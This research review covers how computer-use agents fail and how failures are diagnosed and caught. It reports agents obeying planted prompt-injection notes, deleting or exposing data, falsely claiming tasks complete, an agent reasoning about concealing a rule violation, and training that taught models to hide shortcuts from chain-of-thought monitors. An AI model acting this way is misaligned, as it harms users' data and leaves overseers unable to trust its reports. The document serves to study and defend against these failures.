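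All 62 failures came from fairly small models, 41 of them from a single model. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which completed 92% of a set of tasks at the first attempt, they found only three that recurred reliably. On replay with nothing changed, the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations, so the researchers could not use these failures. As agents improve, more of their remaining failures may disappear on a second try, and investigators will need many more continuations to learn anything from them.

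### Whether the restored state is the same state

Replay depends on restoring everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. They saved 24 states and checked that the restored copies were identical. The restored runs still diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

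The saved files omitted the position in the random-number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so only comparing them with the original run revealed the problem. Once the researchers saved the missing position, all the differences disappeared. The final grade was the same throughout because the script kept retrying until it succeeded. A model might have reacted differently to an extra error message.

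Model hosting adds another source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted model, and none of four comparable calls produced the same output. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a hosted agent may need many continuations per condition even if the desktop is restored perfectly.

### Correcting the click, the plan or the goal

These experiments are used to find which step to change. Changing different parts of a single step could also help identify the type of error. The test below is based on reasoning, and no published study has validated it.

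The investigator restores the invoice run to the moment before the harmful click and prepares three versions, each with one correction:

1. **Coordinates.** Keep the agent's plan and click the exact centre of whatever the plan names. If the plan was to delete April's invoice, the corrected click goes to April's bin.
2. **Plan.** Keep the goal as the agent has stated it, replace the plan with one that achieves that goal, and let the agent do its own clicking.
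3. **Goal.** Restate the request without ambiguity, for example "archive the invoice dated March and change no other record", and let the agent plan and click for itself.

The investigator must make each correction separately. If the agent had a different goal from the user's, giving it a plan written for the user's goal would correct both the goal and the plan at once. The investigator also needs two controls, one that repeats the original click and another that lets the agent choose again with nothing changed. The corrected click should be compared with the first control, and the corrected goal and corrected plan should each be compared with the second.

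If the failure recurs reliably, the different causes should produce different results:

| Cause of the deletion | Correct only the coordinates | Correct only the plan | Correct only the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent aimed at March's archive icon and missed | Rescued | Still fails | Still fails |
| The agent believed the bin only hides a row | Still fails | Rescued | Still fails |
| The agent misunderstood which invoice the user meant | Still fails | Still fails | Rescued |
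| The agent obeyed a note on the page | Still fails | Still fails | Rescued if it now ignores the note |
| Training gave the agent a tendency to empty lists | Still fails | Still fails | Uncertain |

Suppose an investigator runs each version 20 times, and the agent completes the task in 18 runs with corrected coordinates, 3 with a corrected plan and 2 with a restated goal. If it succeeds in none of the runs that repeat the original click and in 2 of the runs where it chooses again, the most likely explanation is a perceptual slip. If it succeeds in 19 of the 20 runs where it chooses again, the original failure was a rare event, and the test can't identify its type. Smaller effects take more runs to detect, and an investigator would need about 90 runs of each version to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%.

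The investigator should also look at what the agent does after a corrected click. An agent that only misclicked should carry on with the task, while one that meant to delete April may return to the bin a few steps later. The second agent would fail the task, but its return to the bin is more informative than the failure.

Zhan and colleagues' reworded requests resemble the goal correction, and Zhou and colleagues' detailed menu instructions resemble the plan correction. Both experiments changed whole tasks instead of a single step, so neither could show why a particular run failed.

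### Where the test can mislead

A correction can work for a reason other than the intended one. The restated goal mentions the invoice date, which may prompt the agent to reread the row labels and so correct a perceptual slip. A new plan that includes the instruction "use the icon in the top row" does some of the agent's grounding for it. Any added text might also make the agent more careful. Adding neutral text of the same length, one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's four edits, would help rule this out.

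Restating the goal can also correct a lapse, so the overseer needs the log to determine whether the agent lost the goal or never understood it. For a suspected injection, removing the note is a cleaner test than restating the request, since the agent could still obey the note if it remained. If the agent misread April's row as March's, enlarging the screenshot is more informative than moving the click, because the agent still has to read the row itself.

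Many runs can't be replayed faithfully. A shop may have sold out of the item, or a website may have changed its layout. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that a text log is not enough to recreate hidden state, irreversible operations or external services that change. An investigator also can't send a customer 80 trial emails or repeat a real payment. The practical choice is to rerun the task in a copy of the system with simulated services, but the result then depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

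Even when a replay is faithful, the change that rescues the run may not correct the original cause of the failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the amount would rescue the run, but only reading the policy would help with the next customer. Similarly, correcting a click can save April's invoice while the agent still confuses the two icons. If an agent has a trained tendency to empty lists, restating the goal may stop it from deleting anything this time without removing the tendency.

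## Recognising actions that serve the wrong goal

A replay can show that an agent followed an attacker's note, but only after the invoice has gone. To stop such an action in time, an overseer has to compare it with what the user asked for. *When Actions Go Off-Task*, which researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon published in February 2026, defines that comparison and tests a program that automates it.

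### What makes an action misaligned

The definition covers one proposed action at a time. Given the user's instruction, the steps so far and the current screen, an action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent takes it in service of the user's instruction, and not of some other directive, such as text that an attacker has placed on a web page.
2. It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
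3. One can reasonably see it as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

An action that fails any of these conditions is misaligned, and each one has a matching category. "Malicious instruction following" means obeying an attacker's text. "Harmful unintended behavior" means exposing, corrupting or deleting something without an attacker's involvement. "Other task-irrelevant behavior" is harmless but pointless, like opening an unrelated program. An aligned action can be inefficient or unsuccessful, as long as it is a genuine attempt at the task.

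These categories don't correspond to the human error classes. If an agent aims at March's archive icon and hits April's bin, it is trying to do what the user asked, but it deletes an invoice, so the action counts as harmful unintended behavior. The same deletion also counts if the agent thinks the bin only hides a row, or if it tends to empty lists because of its training. The researchers give reasoning failures as a typical cause. Calling an action misaligned therefore doesn't establish whether the agent was pursuing a goal of its own, had a bad plan or missed its target.

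### Collecting and labelling the steps

The researchers' benchmark, MisActBench, has 2,264 labelled steps from 558 runs, 1,264 of them aligned and 1,000 misaligned. The researchers collected examples of agents obeying attackers by running agents on four existing test suites that hide instructions in web pages, pop-ups and documents. They kept only the runs in which the attack worked.

In the runs from those test suites, the researchers found 158 misaligned actions that no attacker had caused. Only about a sixth of these were harmful, so the researchers added more harmful examples. A language model took an ordinary run, picked one of 13 templates, such as "delete file", and adapted it to a particular point in the run. An agent then carried out this subgoal as a separate task, and the researchers inserted the essential actions into the ordinary run and replayed the combined run. In their example,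 a user wants a video's subtitles saved as a separate file. The agent saves them, checks the result and then deletes the video, as if tidying up.

One annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty region. Three others labelled the remaining steps independently, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, which measures agreement among more than two raters). However, they were judging how each action fitted the request, not the cause of a failure. They could also see the screen after the action, which a detector that runs before the action cannot.

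These choices removed most slips from the benchmark. A click that misses a button often lands on an empty region, and the annotator discarded such clicks. The planted actions also contain few slips, because an agent ordered to delete a video aims at the right file. A sixth of 158 is about 26, so roughly 184 of the 210 harmful unintended steps must have come from planted subgoals. A detector could therefore do very well on this benchmark without having to distinguish a stray click on Delete from a deliberate one.

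### How DeAction checks an action

The detector, DeAction, intercepts each action before the harness performs it. It uses the request, the history, the screenshot and the action, but not the agent's written reasoning, so it also works with agents that write none.

1. **Fast check.** A language model decides whether the action is plainly a normal step of the task, such as opening the mail program to send an email. It gives a one-sentence reason, and an action that passes goes ahead.
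2. **Systematic analysis.** For any other action, a model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and judges whether they fit the request.
3. **Correction.** If the action looks misaligned, the agent receives the analysis and proposes another action, which DeAction checks in turn. In the live tests, the agent had up to three such attempts.

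After each step, another model compares the screens before and after and describes the change in a sentence or so. DeAction uses these descriptions as its history. Each description takes about 41 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while a screenshot takes more than 1,000. DeAction was also more accurate with the descriptions than with screenshots.

Running on GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction had a precision of 89.9%, meaning about nine in ten of its warnings were right. Its recall was 76.8%, so it missed almost a quarter of the misaligned actions. Two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted for screen agents, had similar recall, but around four in ten of their warnings were false.

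The researchers also broke down the results by category, and asked DeAction to name the category of each action it flagged:

| Category | Labelled steps | Share that DeAction caught | Share of its category labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction following | 562 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| Harmful unintended behavior | 210 | 73.8% | 40.6% |
| Other task-irrelevant behavior | 228 | 67.7% | 55.7% |

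The detection rates average 81% when weighted by the number of steps. This is above the headline recall of 76.8%, so the rates probably come from a different run or configuration. The last column matters more for diagnosis. When DeAction labelled a flagged action as harmful unintended behavior, it was wrong more than half the time, even with only three categories.

### Injected instructions

Prompt injection is the easiest source of goal error to recognise because the attacker's text usually appears in what the agent received. It is harder to spot when the user has asked the agent to follow a document. In one MisActBench run, the user wanted to download a dataset and pointed the agent to a page with the information it needed. An attacker had added a line to the page telling readers to open ten terminals. The agent had already downloaded the file, but it started opening terminals anyway, and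 DeAction accepted this as part of the documented procedure. The added line was written like an ordinary instruction, so a reader had to know that downloading one file doesn't require ten terminals to recognise the attack.

The category can also include slips. The labelling guide covers any step in which planted content diverts the agent, even if the agent only clicks a harmless advertisement. But an agent may click an advertisement because it missed the link beside it. DeAction's instructions go further and count clicking an advertisement's close button as a deviation, although the agent may click it only to see the page underneath.

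The researchers tested DeAction in live runs on the 50 tasks in RedTeamCUA, a test suite of injection attacks, where attacks had succeeded most often. They also ran it on ordinary OSWorld tasks. Each cell gives the result without DeAction, then with it.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User's task done despite an attack | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% / 6% | 44% / 76% | 42.9% / 40.7% |
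| OpenAI's computer-use model | 42% / 4% | 82% / 84% | 26.0% / 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% / 2% | 48% / 60% | 39.0% / 39.6% |

DeAction cut successful attacks by at least 90% for every agent. For OpenCUA-72B, a system-prompt warning about injections lowered the attack success rate only from 32% to 24%. However, with only 50 tasks, each one counts for 2 percentage points, and the true rates could be several points higher. The attacks also predate DeAction, so nobody had designed them to get past it.

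DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps in ordinary tasks with no attacker, nearly as many as the 17.8% it flagged under attack. The researchers count all the flagged steps as misaligned and report that agents corrected 78% of them, but "corrected" only means that DeAction accepted a later proposal. The live tests used a faster model, GPT-5.1 Instant, and its benchmark scores imply that it flags about a quarter of aligned actions. False alarms alone could therefore explain every flag in the ordinary tasks. They seem to have done little harm, since success rates barely changed, but the checks took about a quarter of the time per step.

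### Harm from ordinary requests

Goal errors also occur without an attacker. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built AutoElicit, a system that searches for innocent requests that lead agents to do damage. They looked only for harm that the agent had worked towards, and excluded cases such as an agent clicking Delete instead of Save after correctly understanding that the user wanted to keep the file.

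AutoElicit starts from an ordinary OSWorld task. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and rewords the request slightly to make the harm more likely. Other models check that the request still sounds like something a user would say and doesn't ask for the harm. The agent then carries out the request, and a judge model examines the run. If nothing harmful happened, AutoElicit uses the results to reword the request again, up to ten times.

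In one case, the user wanted a restricted account for SSH, a way of logging in to a computer remotely. The agent turned on password login for every account on the machine, which made the whole system easier to break into. Across 361 starting points, AutoElicit found that agents tended not to protect data or limit the scope of their changes unless the request told them to. For example, when agents were given vague requests to clean something up, they deleted far too much.

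AutoElicit drew harmful behaviour from Claude Haiku 4.5 in up to 72.5% of its attempts on operating-system tasks and 60.8% on tasks involving several applications. In a sample run on Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were between 85% and 87%. These rates don't measure how often agents do harm in normal use, because AutoElicit kept rewording each request until the agent did harm or it ran out of tries. For Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted only tasks on which five runs with the original wording had caused no harm. When they tried 117 of the requests that had led to harm on seven other agents, three times each, between 35% and 54% led to harm at least once.

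The judge also overcounted harm. People confirmed 79.5% of the verdicts of harm they checked. In 30 especially severe operating-system cases with Opus 4.5, the judge found harm in 93.3% and people confirmed it in 56.7%.

To exclude slips, Jones and colleagues looked for a harmful plan in the agent's written reasoning, which they acknowledge is an imperfect proxy. OpenAI's Operator writes no reasoning, so the judge could use only its actions and the screen. Operator had higher rates than Haiku, at 81.6% and 67.8%, but some of its cases may be slips that the judge could not recognise.

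Even with the agent's full reasoning, the method only separates planned harm from unplanned harm, and planned harm can come from a planning mistake as well as a goal error. The agent in the SSH case may have thought that the user wanted password login for everyone, which would be a goal error. Or it may have understood the request but believed that a restricted account could not work without the global change, which would be a planning mistake. In both cases, its reasoning would contain a plan to change the global setting. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the agent thought the user wanted.

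### Pursuing a task that should have stopped

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep pursuing a request when the context should have made them stop or ask. They call this blind goal-directedness, and wrote 90 desktop tasks to provoke it, 30 for each of three patterns. For each run, a judge model decided whether the agent showed an intention to act this way and whether it carried that intention out. The figures are averages over nine models from 2024 and 2025.

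| Pattern | Example | Intention shown | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Posting the contents of a file as a comment when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is ambiguous | Running one of two scripts without reading it, which deletes all the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing contradictory or impossible goals | "Protecting" confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

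The overall average for intentions was 80.8%. Shayegani and colleagues had refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so this figure also doesn't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. Current models may do better.

Unlike an agent that obeys an attacker, these agents do what the user literally asked but fail to serve the user's purpose. Most of these cases are therefore misread requests, and a fixed unwanted aim would explain them poorly. When Shayegani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to pause before each step and reflect on the context, the share of runs with a blind intention fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. Such a reminder would be less likely to remove an aim that the agent pursued for its own sake.

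### Competent pursuit and persistence

An overseer who suspects a goal error can look at what the agent did next. A slip is usually a single wrong action, and an agent that detects it should try to correct it. If the agent instead confirms the deletion of April's invoice, empties the recycle bin and reports that the job is done, it looks as if deleting the invoice was its goal.

Much of this also fits an innocent explanation. An agent would confirm just as readily if it had misread April's row as March's and the bin as an archive box, or if it had a false belief about the bin. A competent sequence of actions is therefore evidence mainly against a stray click. Steps that serve only the harmful goal are more informative. For instance, an agent that thought it was archiving March's invoice would have no reason to search for backup copies of April's.

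The strength of such evidence also depends on how common goal errors are. Suppose that 5% of an agent's wrongful deletions are goal errors, and that it empties the recycle bin after 80% of those but only 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 wrongful deletions, 40 goal errors and 95 other errors would be followed by an emptied bin. An overseer who saw the agent empty the bin should therefore raise the estimated chance of a goal error from 5% to about 30%, which is still less likely than not.

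An agent that makes clumsy mistakes may also be pursuing the wrong goal. In Shayegani and colleagues' tests, the small model Llama-3.2-11B looked safer than GPT-4.1 only because it failed more often to carry out its blind intentions. It showed such intentions in 88.8% of runs and carried them out in 17.7%, while GPT-4.1 showed them in 84.4% and carried them out in 54.1%.

Persistence after a correction seems to be stronger evidence of a wrong goal, but it can also mislead. The correction may never have reached the model, as may have happened when Summer Yue told her email agent to stop, or a summary may have dropped it. If two icons look alike to the agent, it may accept the correction and then click the wrong one again. Some agents also treat any obstacle as a technical problem to get around. When Shayegani and colleagues asked for a 20,000 GB partition on a virtual machine whose disk was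 far too small, agents that failed in the graphical program kept trying to do what the user had asked by running powerful terminal commands, and sometimes left the machine unable to start.

An agent that changes its action after a correction may still have been pursuing the wrong goal. In the RedTeamCUA runs, agents produced an action that DeAction accepted within two revisions in 83% of flagged steps. Some of those flags were false alarms, but the result suggests that an agent following an attacker's instruction will often drop it when corrected. Persistence is more informative if the overseer first confirms that the correction is in the model's input, then checks whether the agent looks for another way to reach the same end, which would be hard to explain as a misclick.

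### Stated reasons

The agent sometimes states its motive in its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to check the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for reward hacking on coding tasks. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored. They found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the actions and outputs, even when the monitor was weaker than the model it checked.

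*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. The agent identified a clear rule in its system prompt and saw that it could comply by refusing, but it broke the rule and reasoned about concealing this from the user. An agent that had merely slipped would have no reason to plan a concealment, so this is strong evidence of a violation. The agent's goal is less clear. It also reasoned about what evaluators could observe, so it may have been trying to get a good score, or it may have wanted to give the user some answer rather than none.

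An agent's stated reasons can look more sinister than they are. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' runs, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone full access to the user's files was insecure, suggested a safer setting, and said the insecure command was the next step if the user still wanted it. It then typed that command, and it seems to have taken the original request as a yes. A test for execution gaps might count this as a right plan with a wrong action, but the agent had made no slip. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 called a huge partition unsafe and unrealistic, then decided to proceed "as requested". Both agents knew about the risk, but what they wrote suggests they were deferring to the user rather than pursuing a separate aim.

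### When the reasoning is silent

Finding no bad motive in an agent's written reasoning is reassuring only if the agent would have written one down, and training can change whether it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

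Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report about a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

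Developers may cause the same problem without penalising the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in toy environments that penalised models only for their final output. Models penalised for mentioning a certain form of cheating there stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. More generally, a system with reason to hide its aim could make a purposeful act look like a slip.

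How much silence in a model's reasoning means therefore depends on how the model was trained. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought more than once. It adds that OpenAI seems to have avoided this error, and that OpenAI's models appear quite willing to describe an intent to misbehave. But some of a model's thinking may never become text. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

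Behaviour in a test has a similar weakness. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. An investigator who reruns the invoice task in a copy of the accounting system should make the copy realistic, because an agent that recognises a test may leave April's invoice alone.

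## Preventing and catching slips at each step

A slip leaves a mismatch between what the agent meant to do and what it did, so a program can look for that mismatch without knowing the agent's ultimate goal. It can check the target before the click, check the screen afterwards, and watch the next few steps for signs that the agent is stuck.

### Before the click

The simplest check compares the element at the chosen coordinates with the one named in the plan. If the plan names the archive icon for March and the accessibility tree shows the delete button for April at that position, the harness can stop the click. It should read the screen again immediately before clicking. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most screen agents choose an action from a screen they observed before or at the start of their reasoning, and they generally don't revise the choice if the screen then changes.

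When there is no usable tree, a model has to identify the element from the screenshot. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, from June 2026, trains an 8-billion-parameter critic to do this. The harness draws a red X on the screenshot at the proposed coordinates. The critic names what is under the X, compares it with the agent's stated intention, predicts how the screen will change, and judges whether that change would serve the user's request. If the critic rejects the action, it picks one of 12 error types and explains the problem, and the agent revises the action.

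In one case, an agent wrote that it would click the Sales menu, but its coordinates pointed to the Catalog icon next to it. An older critic relied on the written intention and approved the click, while the new one detected the mismatch. To keep the new critic from doing the same, the researchers hid the agent's intention in 30% of the training examples. Without this step, success on a phone benchmark fell from 51.5% to 47.1%.

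The critic also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved. With both functions on, the agents completed more tasks on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-32B, alone / with critic | Gemini 3 Flash, alone / with critic |
|---|---|---|
| WebArenaLite-v2 (web) | 13.0% / 25.3% | 30.5% / 45.5% |
| AndroidLab (phone) | 44.2% / 51.5% | 58.0% / 61.6% |
| WindowsAgentArena (desktop) | 35.7% / 38.0% | 35.8% / 44.2% |

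Much of this improvement probably has little to do with slips. On the web tasks, the action check alone raised Gemini's success from 30.0% to 35.1%, while the summary alone raised it to 42.9%. The summary helps with lapses, because it reminds the agent what it has already done. It also adds less time than the action check. With Qwen, an average step took 8.2 seconds without the critic, 11.5 with the summary, 15.2 with the action check and 17.4 with both.

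On a separate set of labelled actions, the critic wrongly rejected only 1.9% of the good ones. But its published scores imply that it caught about 18% of the bad ones, which included poor choices as well as missed targets. At those rates, if an agent got 10 of every 1,000 clicks wrong, the critic would stop about 2 of them, along with 19 correct clicks. It also did poorly on fine visual differences, and approved a click on dark red when the user had asked for red.

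Another approach is to stop asking the model for coordinates. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android agent that runs as an app on the phone. For simple steps, the app lists the elements on the screen, a small model picks one, and the app taps inside that element's boundaries. This prevents the tap from missing the chosen element, though the model can still choose the wrong one. The method works best where the accessibility tree supplies the boundaries. On 14 test screens, a model that had to locate elements from the screenshot gave a correct tap position for only 26.4% of the elements.

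Before Coati taps a button that commits the user to something, such as Submit, Send or Pay, a model also checks whether the screen shows every value the task requires. In one run, this stopped an order for two copies when the user had asked for three. Such buttons are rare, so the check adds only about one model call per task. It depends on the button's label, so a bin icon with no label might not trigger it. If the check fails to run, the tap goes ahead.

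### After the click

Judging whether an action worked requires knowing what should have happened. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained phone agents to write down the expected effect of each action. At the next step, the agent compares that prediction with the new screen and reports either success or no change. During training, the agent earned 1 point for a correct report, lost 0.5 for overlooking a success, and lost 2 for claiming success when nothing had changed.

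The researchers then gave agents an unchanged screen and a history that listed the last action as carried out. Their 7B agent chose a correct recovery action in 52.5% of cases. UI-TARS-7B repeated the failed action least often, in 13.4% of cases, but it recovered in only 45.5% because it often chose another wrong action.

Zhang and colleagues built their training examples on the assumption that a wrong action usually leaves the screen unchanged. This holds for a click on an empty area, but a click that deletes April's invoice instead of March's does change the screen, and an agent that only checks for a change would count it as a success. The expected effect has to be specific enough to rule this out, for example "March's row disappears and April's row stays".

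On steps that need careful reasoning, Coati uses a model to compare the screens before and after the action and choose one of five outcomes: the expected change happened, the action failed, the agent ended up somewhere that does not fit the task, something else changed, or the evidence is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, Coati looks again instead of assuming success.

On simple steps, the app gathers the evidence without an extra model call. It divides each of the two screens into a grid, finds the cells that changed near the target, and reads the target's text and state, such as whether a switch is now on. It reports no change only if every cell is the same, because the only sign that a tap worked may be a change in a small counter beside a plus button.

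Coati also checks the agent's claim to have finished. Ying and colleagues tested it on the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, with every step on the careful route. With its checks on, 16 of 299 accepted claims of completion were false (5.4%), compared with 9 of 112 (8.0%) without them. With so few false claims, the difference could be chance. Coati completed 86.5% of tasks on average over three trials with the checks, and 89.7% in a single trial without them.

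After the checks rejected 61 claims, the agent completed 40 of the tasks and reported failure on the other 21. The checks rejected about 20 claims per trial, more than twice the number of false claims in the trial without checks, so many of the rejected claims may have been correct.

Some results don't appear on the screen. A camera's viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo, and a brightness slider looked full when the setting was still short of the maximum. In another test, the agent had to hide six sold listings. It hid one and declared the task complete, and the check passed because the other five were further down the page. Coati now also records which items it has handled and whether it reached the end of the list, and it completed that task in all five later runs.

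### Repeated actions that change nothing

An agent that ignores a failed click often makes the same click again. This was the most common cause of failure in the audit of 150 runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* suggests scanning logs for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, which needs no model calls. The auditors had not tested such a scan, and they warn that it would wrongly flag agents that are waiting for a page to load.

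*VLAA-GUI* (2026) applies a similar rule during the run. If the agent takes the same action on the same target twice with no visible change, it must try another method, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. If the same screen comes up three times without progress, the agent must change its whole strategy.

Slow pages make thresholds like these hard to set. *WaitLens* (2026) reports that loading can take from under a second to tens of seconds, and that an agent that looks too early may act on a blank screen. The Chinese delivery company Meituan handled this in one setup by waiting 20 seconds after every action, which would add an hour and 46 minutes to a long desktop run of 318 actions.

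An agent works faster if it waits only when the screen gives a reason to. Under the rules in *PrecogUI* (2026), an agent that sees a blank screen waits briefly, then goes back or refreshes. If the screen is merely unchanged, the agent first retries with better aim. Coati counts consecutive failures of the same action on the same target and screen, excluding waits.

Such exemptions seem to matter. In an earlier trial, Coati stopped 14 of the 32 failed runs too soon, and another 10 ran out of steps after the agent mistook newly opened apps for blank screens. Ying and colleagues changed the stopping rule, made the agent wait for apps to appear and fixed its handling of sliders. Together, these changes allowed nine of the failed tasks to succeed.

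Repetition can also be legitimate, as when an agent scrolls through a long list. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) therefore uses a rule that takes little compute to flag possible loops, then has the agent's own model confirm them. Lee and Choi also found that telling a small model about its loop did little good. After a written warning, Qwen3-VL-30B repeated the exact same action 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of the runs still failed.

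Their alternative, a loop breaker, samples four more actions from the model, discards any that would continue the loop, and chooses from the rest. In one case, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V with an empty clipboard, although another sampled action would have typed the web address directly. The full method raised success on OSWorld by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points, but it also checks the agent's claims that it has finished. Only Qwen3-VL-8B was tested with the loop breaker alone, and it gained 2 points.

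If the agent clicks Send and the message goes out without visible confirmation, retrying may send it twice. Requiring the agent to try another method can also lead it to use shell commands, which can do more damage than a click. For actions that are hard to undo, it is safer for the agent to first check elsewhere whether the action worked, such as in the Sent folder.

### How often agents recover

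*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery directly with GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark published in May. The benchmark draws on about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents. Experts found the step that caused each failure, labelled the error and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The benchmark replays a run up to the error, or to 1, 3 or 5 steps past it, and then hands the desktop and the history to the agent under test. Varying the error and the handover point gives 1,216 cases.

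| Agent | Success, 1 step after the error | Success, 5 steps after | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 44.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 37.2% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Every agent did worse when it took over later, which is a reason to check each step instead of only the finished task. Noticing an error also wasn't enough, because the agent still had to click the right thing afterward. GPT-5.1 noticed errors about equally often with and without Jedi, a separate grounding model, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi.

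Recovery also depended on the type of error:

| Error before the handover | Runs with this label | Average success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong interface element | 64 | 43.1% |
| Action with no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Grounding failure | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Misunderstood the objective | 23 | 16.7% |
| Wrong file, cells or other target | 40 | 12.7% |

Agents recovered from missed clicks more often than from misunderstandings, perhaps because a missed click is easier to see and leaves the plan intact. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the errors occurred in different tasks, some harder than others. A run also counted as a success if the agent eventually completed the task, even if it made a harmful mistake along the way. In a real account, it might delete April's invoice before archiving March's.

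Bu and colleagues also trained agents on examples of recovery. With 100,000 training steps in total, agents scored highest on OSWorld, at 21.4%, when 10% of the steps showed an agent reflecting on an error. Raising that share to 30% cut the score to 14.8%, lower than with no such steps. Even their best agents sometimes wasted steps by reflecting too much.

### Training the plan and the action separately

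Run-time checks slow down every step, so it would be better if the agent made fewer slips in the first place. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't target slips precisely. In the method that Cai and colleagues started from, the model makes several attempts at a step, and each attempt gets a score for its action. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token in the attempt, so if the agent writes a good plan and then clicks the wrong icon, training discourages both.

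PACT, a training method published in November 2026, treats the two parts differently. It first selects execution gaps, using a program that looks for an explicit plan in the last four sentences of the reasoning and compares it with a reference action. The program selects an attempt only if the plan matches the reference, the action does not match the plan, and the action falls short of full marks.

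For a selected attempt, PACT then protects the plan. If Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and Eᵢ is 1 for a selected attempt and 0 for any other, the advantage that applies to token t is

Ãᵢ,ₜ = max(Aᵢ, 0) if Eᵢ = 1 and token t is part of the plan

Ãᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ otherwise

PACT can still reward a correct plan, but it doesn't penalize the plan for the action that followed. If an attempt has an advantage of −0.9, ordinary training applies −0.9 to every token, while PACT applies 0 to a correct plan and −0.9 to everything else, including the action.

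The last part repairs the action. The program copies the attempt, keeps its reasoning word for word, and replaces the wrong action with the reference action. Training then makes the reference action more likely than the wrong one after the same reasoning. The comparison counts only the action tokens, so the model learns which action to take once it has written a good plan.

Cai and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, training separate versions for phones and desktops. The last column shows how often the phone version's actions matched its plans on AndroidControl when the agent was given only the overall goal.

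| Training | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | Action matched plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 60.34% | 40.92% | 83.7% |
| Repair wrong actions, whatever the plan | 61.21% | 41.19% | 80.0% |
| Repair only actions that followed a right plan | 62.93% | 42.55% | 86.4% |
| PACT, which also protects the plan | 68.97% | 44.17% | 89.7% |

PACT completed 80 of the 116 phone tasks, up from 70, and 163 of the 369 desktop tasks, up from 151. These gains could partly be luck, though the four methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. Most of the gain on phones came from protecting the plan. The model also became better at following a given plan. When given the 23 valid plans that the ordinary version had followed with wrong app launches, the PACT version chose the right action all 23 times, compared with 13 for the ordinary version.

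The second row of the table shows that correcting actions without looking at the plan made the agent slightly more successful but less likely to do what it had written. If the plan is wrong and training pushes the action towards the right answer anyway, the agent learns to act against its own reasoning, and its log becomes a worse guide to its behaviour for anyone who reads it.

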